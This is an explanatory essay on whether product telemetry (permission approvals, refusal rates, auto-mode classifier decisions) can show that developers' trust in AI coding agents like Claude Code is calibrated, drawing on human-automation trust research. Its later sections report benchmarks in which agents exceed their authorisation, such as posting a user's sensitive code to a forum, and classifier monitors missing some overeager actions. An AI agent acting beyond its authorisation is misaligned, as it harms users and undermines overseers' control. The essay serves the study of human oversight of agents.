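# Inferring whether people's trust in AI agents is calibrated from product usage data

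## Trust, reliance and the records an agent product keeps

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or editing files. Companies that offer agents collect telemetry, which is an automatic record of what users and the software do. For a coding agent, telemetry can show how often users approve the actions it proposes, how long it works without them and how often they interrupt it. Companies and researchers have begun to treat these figures as evidence of how much people trust an agent and whether that trust matches what the agent deserves. Most of the public evidence concerns one product, Claude Code, and comes from its maker, Anthropic.

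Suppose a developer uses Claude Code for a week. Before the agent edits a file or runs a command, it shows a permission prompt where the developer can approve or refuse that action. The developer approves nearly every one. They may have learned from months of work with the agent where it goes wrong, and approved these actions because they were sound, or they may have stopped reading the prompts on the second day. The company can't tell which happened, because it has only the clicks and they are the same in both cases.

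### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), John D. Lee and Katrina See defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals when they are uncertain and could be harmed. The agent can be a machine or another person. Reliance is the observable behaviour of letting the agent's output or action stand.

Lee and See took the link between trust and reliance from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Workload, self-confidence, shortage of time and the effort of using the machine come between them, so trust guides reliance but does not determine it.

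Trust and reliance can occur separately. A developer with a release due in an hour may distrust the agent's database code but approve it because there is no time to write it by hand. In the click data, that approval looks like trust. A developer at a bank may trust the agent completely but still review every change line by line because the bank requires it, which looks like wariness in the same data.

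*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a position paper on explainable AI, compares two experiments that set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and measured trust as the percentage of cases in which people went along with the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask people how far they trusted a university admissions algorithm. The first experiment measured reliance, as an approval rate does, and the second measured an attitude.

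The two measures can disagree. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers who record only behaviour may wrongly conclude that people trust a system. They cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. The studies behind this warning are mostly about advice from decision aids, and Scharowski and colleagues accept that trust influences reliance on average. A rise in approvals is therefore some evidence of a rise in trust, and it is stronger evidence if deadlines, tasks and the product itself stayed the same.

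Some philosophers argue that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them, because an object cannot knowingly betray anyone. Even if they are right, researchers can still ask the practical question of whether people rely on an agent when they should.

### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is for the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Trust can also vary in specificity. A developer may trust an agent to write tests but not to alter a production database, and a single level of trust in the agent would be too high for one task or too low for the other. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a user's trust barely changes when a much better or worse model replaces the old one, its resolution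 is low.

Lee and See use two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997) for the resulting behaviour. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of using them. For AI agents, the usual terms are overreliance (accepting what one should have refused) and underreliance (refusing what one should have accepted).

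The ship also shows why calibration is hard to see in behaviour. On any voyage where the navigation system worked, a crew that never checked it would have reached port just like a crew that had good reason to trust it. Overtrust and calibrated trust leave the same record until the system makes a mistake. An approval log doesn't contain the user's attitude or show whether the approved actions were sound. To distinguish overtrust from calibrated trust, an analyst has to know which of the agent's actions were sound and score people's reliance against that.

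### One session, event by event

A turn is one stretch of agent work, from a user's message until the agent stops. A session is a series of turns in one sitting or conversation. SyFI, a University of Washington project that publishes traces of coding agents, calls a turn a "request".

Claude Code produces two streams of records. One is a log that customers can export to their own systems through OpenTelemetry, a telemetry standard. This export is opt-in, according to Anthropic's documentation. The other stream goes to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes it only in general terms, as operational metrics on latency, reliability and usage patterns, without code or file paths. Outsiders can examine only the exported log field by field, and what follows relies on Anthropic's description of that log as of November 2026.

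When a developer sends Claude Code a message, such as a request to fix a failing test, Claude Code logs an event with the time and the length of the message. It leaves out the text unless the customer has turned on text logging. An identifier links this event to everything that happens until the next message. Claude Code also logs a message event for turns it starts on its own, so a count of these events can overstate how often a person wrote something.

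Next, the log records each of the agent's calls to the underlying model, with its cost, duration and number of tokens (the units of text a model processes). The agent then reads the test file. If this needs no permission, the user sees no prompt, and the log records that Claude Code accepted the action automatically.

Now the agent tries to edit a file. No rule or setting allows this, so a permission prompt appears. The developer looks at the proposed change and clicks "Yes". The log records a decision event, marked as accepted by the user. After the edit, it records a result event with the edit's duration and whether it succeeded. When the agent next asks to run the tests, the developer chooses the option not to be asked again, which saves a rule that lets later runs of the same command go through without a prompt. When the agent asks to delete a folder, the developer clicks "No". The log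 records a rejected decision but no result event, because the tool never ran.

Then the agent starts to rewrite a module that has nothing to do with the test, and the developer stops it mid-turn. The documentation lists an outcome for a prompt that the user dismisses, but no event for stopping a turn midway. Someone with only the exported log would have to infer the interruption from what follows, such as an abrupt end and a new message. The end of a turn has no event either, though a tracing feature that is off by default records how long each turn lasted.

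Anthropic can see more than its customers' logs show. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) followed Claude Code sessions from start to finish and timed each turn from when the agent began work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Outsiders don't have this data, so they cannot recompute the published figures on interruptions and unattended work.

Cline, another coding agent, exports similar logs of task execution, conversation turns and tool use when a customer enables OpenTelemetry.

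### Clicks and saved rules

An approval is weak evidence of trust if no person gave it. The log distinguishes a person's click from an automatic decision, with one important exception. Each decision event has a source field with six possible values, which mean the following in an interactive terminal session.

| Source in the log | What happened | Did a person answer a prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| `user_temporary` | The user chose "Yes" for one action, or allowed file reads or edits for the rest of the session | Yes |
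| `user_permanent` | The user chose "Yes" and asked not to see the prompt again, which saved a rule | Yes |
| `user_reject` | The user chose "No" | Yes |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt, which counts as a refusal | No, but a person was there |
| `config` | A saved rule, company policy, permission mode or other automatic check decided | No |
| `hook` | A script attached to the product decided | No |

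The fifth value, "config", covers rules the developer saved earlier, policies the employer imposed on everyone, tools that Claude Code treats as inherently safe, and the verdicts of auto mode, in which a classifier allows or blocks actions in the user's place. These differ a good deal as evidence of trust, since a saved rule was the developer's own choice, while a company policy reflects at most an administrator's trust. Anthropic notes that the source value does not indicate which of them applied. Recent versions of Claude Code add the permission mode and the classifier's verdict to each decision, which narrows the possibilities but does not fully settle which one applied.

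The exception is sessions without an interactive terminal, including those run through the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building other agents on the same software. In these sessions, a later match with a saved rule gets the same label as the original click.

In a made-up example, a developer approves nine permission prompts and refuses one. One of the approvals saves a rule that later admits 190 more commands automatically. The approval rate, the share of permission prompts that users approve, is 9 out of 10, or 90%, but acceptances make up 199 of the 200 logged decisions, or 99.5%. In an interactive session, an analyst can filter out the automatic decisions and recover the 90%. In an Agent SDK session, the source field would label all 199 acceptances as the user's, so the analyst could not use that field to filter out the automatic ones.

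The product's own labels can make it unclear whether the user made a decision. Anthropic describes one of its counters as rising when the user accepts or rejects a file edit, but the sources it lists for that counter include "config".

### What leaves no trace

The log records only what the developer does in the product, so it doesn't show whether they read a proposed change or thought about it before approving it. A developer who opens the file in a separate editor to compare versions, or asks a colleague whether the command is safe, produces the same single click as one who approves by reflex.

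Of the records an agent product keeps, timing comes closest to a record of attention. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code records how long each permission decision took when tracing is on. This is waiting time, so four minutes at a prompt may mean that the user read carefully or was away from the computer. A very short wait is more informative because nobody can read a long change in half a second, though that may be enough time for a short, familiar command.

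Other products measure even this less directly. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, SyFI could only subtract the time a tool spent running from the total time around the call. The difference is an upper bound on waiting because it includes start-up and scheduling. Nine in ten of these gaps lasted 0.31 seconds or less, which is too short for a person to have read and answered anything, so most of those calls probably never waited for a human.

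Claude Code also keeps a running total of active time, which Anthropic says includes typing and reading responses. But the user's part of that total is defined by keyboard interactions, so a developer who studies a change for two minutes without touching a key may add little to it. The total also doesn't show how much time the user spent on each action.

The largest gap in the records is review after the agent has finished. Many developers treat the permission prompts as a formality because their main check is to inspect the whole result before merging it into the shared code. Claude Code counts the commits and pull requests that the agent creates, but these counts don't show whether a human later read them. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit for agents that other companies build on its models. An agent that appears to act alone may have its work reviewed later by people Anthropic cannot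 observe.

The records also contain almost nothing about the user's opinion. Claude Code sometimes asks how the session is going and stores the rating, but Anthropic calls this a product satisfaction metric, and a developer can be satisfied with an agent without trusting it enough to stop checking every line it writes.

No setting can fill these gaps, because none records what the developer was thinking. A customer can, however, choose to log the text of messages and the commands that users approve, which are omitted by default. Without that detail, an analyst may know that someone approved a shell command but not which one.

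### Why the reading matters

Companies that buy Claude Code already treat acceptance as a measure of success. Anthropic's *Claude Code Analytics API* gives them acceptance and rejection rates for the editing tools, and suggests using its metrics to "justify and expand Claude Code adoption internally". An approval raises the acceptance rate by the same amount whether or not the user considered the edit carefully.

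The figures are relevant to makers deciding which actions an agent should take without asking. Claude Code requires manual approval by default. Anthropic found that people turn approvals off more often as they gain experience, and thought the gradual change suggested "a steady accumulation of trust". It added that some of the change may be users adjusting the default to suit their preferences. It also used these findings to advise policymakers against requiring human approval for every action. It argued that such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that the test should be whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and step in.

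Anthropic sells the product, holds the records and would be subject to any rule requiring approval for every action, so each step in the reasoning from usage data to policy needs checking. If experienced users have calibrated trust, their habits are a reasonable guide to setting the defaults. If they are just tired of the prompts, the same data reflect a decline in oversight, and looser defaults would entrench it. Requiring approval for every action would not solve that problem, because people who approve without thinking don't catch mistakes. Careless approval would instead be a reason to limit prompts to the actions where a mistake would do the most harm, or to use checks that don't depend on a tired person reading a dialogue box.

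## What it takes to show that trust is calibrated

To show that a user's trust is calibrated, an analyst needs to know whether each of the agent's outputs was right and whether the user accepted it. For a permission prompt, "right" means that the action ought to go ahead. Each output then falls into one of four cells: right and accepted, right and not accepted, wrong and accepted, or wrong and not accepted.

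| | Agent was right | Agent was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User accepts** | Correct acceptance | Overreliance | All acceptances |
| **User refuses** | Underreliance | Correct refusal | All refusals |

A product log records clicks, so it gives the row totals in the last column but not the four cells. If the log shows 90 acceptances, anywhere from 0 to 90 of the accepted outputs could be wrong. Filling in the cells requires ground truth, an independent record of which outputs were right. A company can get some by planting known errors or by checking later what happened to accepted work.

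Knowing how reliable an agent is on average helps in interpreting acceptance rates, but it isn't enough to show that trust is calibrated. Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs, 90 of them right, and two developers each accept 90. An attentive developer accepts the 90 right outputs and refuses the 10 wrong ones. A careless developer chooses 90 at random, which on average means accepting 81 right outputs and 9 wrong ones, and refusing 9 right outputs and 1 wrong one. Both developers have the same totals in the log, and their acceptance rates match the agent's reliability. But only the attentive developer has discrimination, the ability to rely on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong.

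The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the user refuses, is 100% for the attentive developer and 10% for the careless one. The false-refusal rate, the share of right outputs that the user refuses, is 0% for the attentive developer and 10% for the careless one. The careless developer refuses right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so their refusals carry no information about whether the agent made a mistake.

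### Right on average

If we use a steady 90% acceptance rate as a measure of trust, the careless developer's trust meets Lee and See's criterion of calibration for the agent as a whole. But it doesn't meet their criterion of resolution, because the rate stays at 90% however well or badly the agent does a particular kind of work.

That matters when the agent is better at some things than others. Suppose 80 of the 100 outputs are edits to tests and 20 are database changes, and that 78 of the edits but only 12 of the database changes are right. The careless developer accepts 90% of each kind, which is too few of the edits and far too many of the database changes. This developer's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity. They also list temporal specificity, or how closely trust follows changes over time.

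A developer with functional specificity might accept all 80 test edits and a random half of the database changes. This developer also accepts 90 changes in total, of which 6 are wrong on average. The table compares these three developers with one who accepts everything.

| How the developer decides | Outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Catch rate | False-refusal rate | Correct decisions |
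|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells every case apart | 90 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Accepts nine in ten at random | 90 | 9 | 10% | 10% | 82 |
| Goes by the kind of task | 90 | 6 | 40% | 6.7% | 88 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 90 |

A log that records which tool each prompt concerned can show that someone treats database changes with more suspicion than test edits. This is more informative than a single approval rate, but it doesn't show that the suspicion is deserved, because the log would look the same if the agent wrote excellent database code and poor tests.

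The last row of the table shows that matching the agent's average reliability is a poor goal in itself. The developer who accepts everything makes more correct decisions than the careless developer, whose ten refusals prevent one mistake and block nine good outputs. If users can't detect an agent's errors at all, they do best by always accepting its work or never accepting it, depending on whether the agent or the user is better on average. The harm done by each kind of error also matters. The careless developer's refusals are worthwhile only if accepting one mistake does more harm than refusing nine good outputs, which is plausible when the mistake is deleting a production database but not when it is misnaming a variable.

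### The user's own answer

Even a complete four-cell table doesn't show whether the agent influenced the user. If the agent suggests a correct line of code that a developer was about to write anyway, accepting it counts as a correct acceptance, though the agent didn't change what the developer wrote. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of AI-assisted decisions, therefore holds that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the AI's advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) makes the same objection to studies that record only a single decision made with AI support, because the person might have reached it anyway.

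In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues designed two measures to deal with this. A person first answers a question alone, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. The measures use only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ.

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the right answer.
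- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person kept the right answer.

Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who ignored the AI completely would also score 100% on relative self-reliance, but 0% on relative AI reliance, so the two figures should be read together.

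Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI model was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right half the time. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Their relative AI reliance was 29.6% and their relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The other group also saw which words had influenced the verdict, and scored 38.9% and 69.5%. The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline statistically significant, and the fall in relative self-reliance was not significant.

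In the group without explanations, people switched answers about equally often whether the advice was good or bad. They abandoned a right answer for wrong advice in 28.1% of cases, and a wrong answer for right advice in 29.6%. This suggests that their high self-reliance, meaning the 71.9% of cases in which they kept a right answer despite wrong advice, came mostly from sticking to their first answers. Schemmer and colleagues instead took it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. In the group with explanations, the switching rates were 30.6% and 38.9%, so people distinguished at least somewhat between right and wrong advice.

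A combined score can mislead in a similar way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference. Explanations also did not measurably differ in how they affected people's acceptance of right and wrong advice. A general rise in acceptance improves the combined score whenever right advice outnumbers wrong advice. If a company redesigned its prompts and users approved more actions from a mostly reliable agent, the share of correct decisions would rise even if nobody got better at spotting mistakes.

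Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first, as the two-step procedure requires, prepares people for the question and may make them attached to their own answer. This could explain why relative AI reliance was so low. They suggest instead using answers from people who worked without AI to build a model that predicts what a person would have said. Such a model would be hard to build for a coding agent. Developers hand over a task largely to avoid doing it themselves, so there is rarely a first answer to record, and two good programmers may fix the same bug in different ways.

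### Relying too much and relying in the wrong cases

A user can go wrong by accepting too many outputs overall, or by accepting a sensible number but choosing the wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put a separate figure on each. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. They then compare four scores, measured in whatever payoff the task offers:

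- The **baseline** is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following one's own judgement.
- The **benchmark** is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information in every case.
- The **matched benchmark** is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but can choose the best cases in which to do so.
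- The **actual score** is what the real person achieved.

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that a person and an AI can gain by combining their judgement. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by that gap:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − matched benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (matched benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

To simplify the 90-of-100 example, suppose each developer would have done something different from the agent in all 100 cases, and would have been right only in the 10 where the agent was wrong. Suppose also that each right result earns one point and that the information on the screen is enough to tell when the agent is wrong. The baseline, always following the agent, is then 90, and the benchmark is 100.

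The careless developer follows the agent 90% of the time, which is the ideal level. The matched benchmark is therefore 100, and the reliance loss is zero. But the actual score is 82, so the discrimination loss is 18 ÷ 10, or 1.8. This developer loses almost twice as much as good judgement could have added. For the developer who accepts everything, the matched benchmark and the actual score are both 90, so the reliance loss is 1. The discrimination loss is zero because someone who always accepts has no cases to choose between.

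The framework is also fairer about bad luck than the four-cell table. If a developer accepts a well-tested change that later fails for a reason nobody could have foreseen, the table counts it as overreliance. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has only the same information and would also have accepted the change.

Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Warning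 them to trust the AI less would have helped little, but helping them recognise its weak answers might have helped more.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw it straight away. Asking for a first answer can therefore change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

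In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would do only slightly better than someone who always followed it. Users of an agent that far outperforms them likewise gain little from deciding case by case whether to rely on it. Reading its output carefully could still be worthwhile if its rare mistakes do serious harm.

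An ordinary product log lacks most of what these measures need.

| Input | Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Guo and colleagues' framework | In a product log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent was right | Needed | Needed | No |
| What the user would have done alone, and whether it was right | Needed | Needed | No |
| The user's final decision | Needed | Needed | Partly: the click, but often not what the user did after refusing |
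| The information available in each case | Not needed | Needed | Partly: commands if the customer logs them, but not everything the user saw |
| The value of each outcome | Not needed | Needed | No |

Ground truth from planted errors or later outcomes would fill only the first row. A company could then complete the four-cell table and calculate catch and false-refusal rates, but it still wouldn't know how often the agent had changed a user's mind, or how much better an ideal user would have done. Both methods also assume that the user chooses between two answers, whereas a developer can accept an agent's change and rewrite half of it.

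### What questionnaires add

All these measures score behaviour, so researchers who want to know about the attitude behind it usually ask people. The best-known questionnaire is the Checklist for Trust, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust and found that 16 used this scale.

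*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of trust measures, sorts them using Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model of trust within organisations. In that model, people judge another party's ability, integrity and benevolence. These judgements influence trust, defined as a willingness to act, which then leads to behaviour. Several questions on the checklist closely match the three judgements, and others relate to trustworthiness more loosely. A high score may therefore show that someone thinks well of a system without showing that they are willing to depend on it.

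Questionnaires can help distinguish users who approve an agent's actions because they trust it from those who approve them for other reasons, such as a deadline. A survey before first use can also measure a person's general tendency to trust, which matters less as they gain experience with the agent.

The review points out that nobody can observe trust directly, and that a rating scale reduces it to a single number at one moment, although trust changes during use. It adds that many researchers write their own questions without first checking that the questions measure trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* links this practice to results that other researchers can't reproduce.

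Calibration is also hard to show because trust scores have no natural equivalent in reliability. For example, nobody can say whether a trust score of 5 out of 7 is too high for an agent that is right 90% of the time. Wischnewski and colleagues found three ways that researchers deal with this, each with a drawback.

Researchers most often test for calibration by comparing people who used a more reliable system with people who used a less reliable one. If the first group reports more trust, the researchers count this as calibration, but both groups might still trust their systems far too much. Other researchers calculate how closely trust follows changes in reliability. This is closer to the definition of calibration, but people whose trust moves in the right direction can still change it too much.

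Eighteen papers instead compared behaviour with an ideal. For example, in an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, people looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could pass images to an automated aid. The researchers knew how reliable the aid was and how they would reward speed and accuracy, so they could calculate how many images a person should delegate. Comparing behaviour with an ideal gives an absolute standard, but as Wischnewski and colleagues note, someone may delegate too much just to save effort.

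A company could avoid the problem of units by asking users for a number on the same scale as reliability, such as how many of the agent's next ten database changes they expect to be right. To check their answers, it would still need to know how many of those changes were actually right.

Questionnaire scores predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation. That is respectable for a questionnaire, but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour between people, even though the scale partly asked whether they intended to rely on the AI.

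The links were much weaker in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, which measured trust with four questions. People who reported more trust had slightly higher relative AI reliance (a standardised coefficient of 0.06, where 0 means no link) and slightly lower relative self-reliance (−0.05). This means they followed both good and bad advice slightly more often, so a high trust score is no evidence that a person can tell good advice from bad.

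### Two ideas, one measure

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches. Ten experiments used what the paper calls the traditional view, which amounts to the four-cell table, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two used a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the AI's influence on a decision was helpful or harmful.

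The choice affects how researchers classify an event. Suppose a person starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it. Under the traditional view, this is overreliance, and under the dominance view, it is detrimental reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case because the AI may have had no effect.

The most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies, was whether the final decision was correct. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, the laboratory counterpart of an approval rate. Raees and Papangelis conclude that agreement does not capture appropriate reliance, because it does not reflect whether the advice was right. They reach a similar conclusion about self-reported trust, since people can report high trust in a system only because it agrees with them.

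The experiments also differ from everyday work with an agent. In 20 of the 22, participants gave a first answer and then a revised one, and 20 relied on novices or crowd workers. Seven used a simulated AI. Most looked at isolated decisions, while a developer may work with the same agent for months. Raees and Papangelis add that the measures come mostly from tasks with a fixed right answer, while there is often no such answer for the output of generative AI.

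Benk and Sokol (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct ideas but that researchers measure them in largely the same way. Their example is the number of times a user agrees with an AI's prediction and follows it, which studies have linked to both.

The survey by Wischnewski and colleagues suggests that this is too strong, at least for research up to 2022. The 96 studies it covers usually tested calibration by comparing how trustworthy people found systems of different reliability, and many combined questionnaires with behaviour. Only 18 papers scored reliance against an ideal. The review by Raees and Papangelis can't show whether later work is similar, because it included only studies with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance. Even so, 20 of its 22 studies also collected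 people's opinions.

The criticism fits product data much better. Researchers in a laboratory can give participants a questionnaire, but a company that has only usage logs must use the same clicks as evidence of both attitude and behaviour. An approval rate then serves as a measure of trust in one report and of reliance in another, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two.

Benk and Sokol also question whether ground truth always exists. Assessing calibration requires someone who can judge whether the AI was correct. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which path to take in bad weather. The AI recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The advice was correct about distance, but distance may have been the wrong thing to ask about. They raise the same objection to Guo and colleagues' framework, which requires that the value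 of each outcome be known in advance.

Calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and some of a coding agent's work is well defined. Developers can usually agree on whether a command deleted the wrong folder, but they may disagree about whether a redesigned module is better. The developer who asked for the redesign may only discover what they wanted after seeing the agent's attempt. An analyst can therefore sort approvals of delete commands into right and wrong with some confidence, but whether it was right to approve a redesign would depend on who judged it and when.

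## What approval rates reveal

Anthropic has published two approval rates for Claude Code. The earlier rate, 93%, comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the classifier that can approve actions for the user. The later rate, 97%, comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 product announcement. The announcement also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes for its work, but only 3% of permission prompts.

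Anthropic infers that many users approve prompts by reflex. It concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which users should approve, but it considers a 97% approval rate too high for people who review each command. That conclusion holds only if clearly more than 3% of the prompted actions deserve a refusal, a premise Anthropic doesn't state. If only 1% do, a careful user would approve 99%.

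Anthropic also says people might stop reading the prompts because they have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue" in its engineering post. This makes reflexive clicking plausible, though someone can approve a familiar command quickly without being careless. Finally, Anthropic takes the comparison with plans as a sign that users look harder at some requests than at others.

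The average alone also can't support the claim about "many users". Every user might refuse 3 prompts in 100, or one user in ten might refuse 30 in 100 while the rest refuse none. Neither post reports how much refusal rates vary between users or which users and prompts it counted. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why a classifier should replace manual approval as the default.

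### One equation with three unknowns

Whether 3% is too few refusals depends on the base rate, the share of prompted actions that ought to be refused. Some refusals stop bad actions and the rest stop acceptable ones, so the two kinds must add up to the total:

Refusal rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-refusal rate

This is an accounting identity, so it holds no matter how well users review. The log gives the refusal rate but none of the three quantities on the right-hand side. Very different reviewers can therefore produce the same 30 refusals in 1,000 prompts, as these made-up cases show.

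| Reviewer | Base rate | Catch rate | False-refusal rate | Bad actions refused | Acceptable actions refused | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3% | 100% | 0% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | 1% | 10% | 2.9% | 1 | 29 | 9 |
| Refuses at random | 10% | 3% | 3% | 3 | 27 | 97 |
| Vigilant but fussy | 0.1% | 100% | 2.9% | 1 | 29 | 0 |

The poor reviewer and the fussy one each stop one bad action and 29 acceptable ones. The only difference is that the poor reviewer lets nine bad actions through.

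The identity does put a ceiling on the catch rate. The share of prompts where users refuse an acceptable action can't be negative, so base rate × catch rate can't exceed the refusal rate. Dividing by the base rate gives:

Catch rate ≤ refusal rate ÷ base rate

If users refuse 3% of actions and 6% of actions are bad, users catch at most half of the bad ones. If 10% are bad, they catch at most 30%. If 3% or fewer are bad, users could be catching all of them. Because the refusal rate gives only an upper limit on the share caught, it can show that users catch too few bad actions, but not that they catch enough. Anthropic's inference would be sound if well over 3% of actions were bad.

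By the same reasoning, the false-refusal rate can't exceed the refusal rate divided by (1 − base rate). With a 97% approval rate and a base rate of up to 10%, it is at most 3.3%, which is good evidence that users rarely turn down sound actions at the prompt. This doesn't rule out underreliance in general, because a developer who distrusts the agent may never give it the task.

The identity also shows why the rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret. Users may have stopped reading the requests, newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions, or users may have refused fewer harmless ones. Separating these explanations requires ground truth, such as the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

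### How often agents overstep

Overstepping rates in some recent benchmarks look high enough to support Anthropic's position. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, gave agents 286 tasks in a simulated environment and recorded whether they did something the user had not authorised. In one task, the user lets the agent consult a forum about a compilation error, and the agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its reasoning setting and the software that ran it. On *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the overall rate was almost the same, at 19.51% of tasks.

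The 19.2% figure is a rate per task, not per permission prompt. Zhang and colleagues count a whole run as overstepping if it contains one unauthorised action, and a run can last up to 35 steps. If 19.2% of prompts were for bad actions, users who refuse 3% of prompts could catch at most 15.6% of those actions. But if each task produced 20 prompts, and each overstepping run contained one bad action that triggered a prompt, only about 1% of prompts would be for bad actions. Users who refuse 3% could then catch every bad action.

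Converting the benchmark's rate per run into a rate per prompt would require figures that the benchmark doesn't provide. One run may contain several bad actions, which would raise the rate per prompt. Some bad actions may never trigger a prompt, which would lower it, for example if the agent reads a private file and the product treats reading as safe. Products also tend to require approval for riskier actions, so bad actions may make up a larger share of prompts than of the agent's actions overall.

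The benchmarks are also designed to provoke overstepping. Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their authority, then built tasks with similar pressures, such as vague instructions or an easy shortcut. Only 32 of their 286 tasks concern software development. *SNARE* likewise constructs scenarios to elicit the behaviour it measures. Such tests are useful for comparing agents under pressure, but they don't estimate how often an agent oversteps in ordinary use.

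The wording of a request can matter as much as the choice of agent. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested Claude Code on pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the request stated what the agent was allowed to do. The agent overstepped in 0.0% of scenarios when the request stated this and 17.1% when it didn't. Two companies using the same agent could therefore have quite different base rates of overstepping because their developers write different instructions.

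The few available figures per action are much lower. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and Anthropic counts all of those blocks as false alarms. Its separate test of real overeager actions had only 52 examples. OpenAI tested an automated reviewer on requests that users had approved for Codex to go beyond its sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. The reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests, which came from internal traffic in March 2026, so it disagreed with users in just under 1% of cases.

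These figures are weak evidence that the base rate is below 3%. Both companies tested their own staff's traffic, and Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the 52 overeager actions. A classifier is also designed mainly to detect danger, whereas a user can rightly refuse a harmless command that wastes time. If 0.4% of actions were dangerous, a user who caught all of them and refused 30 of every 1,000 prompts would refuse 4 because of danger and 26 because of some other objection.

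People also disagree about which actions need permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked three computer science students whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse in each of 156 scenarios. All three agreed on only 79. Their agreement on the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all was 0.543, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

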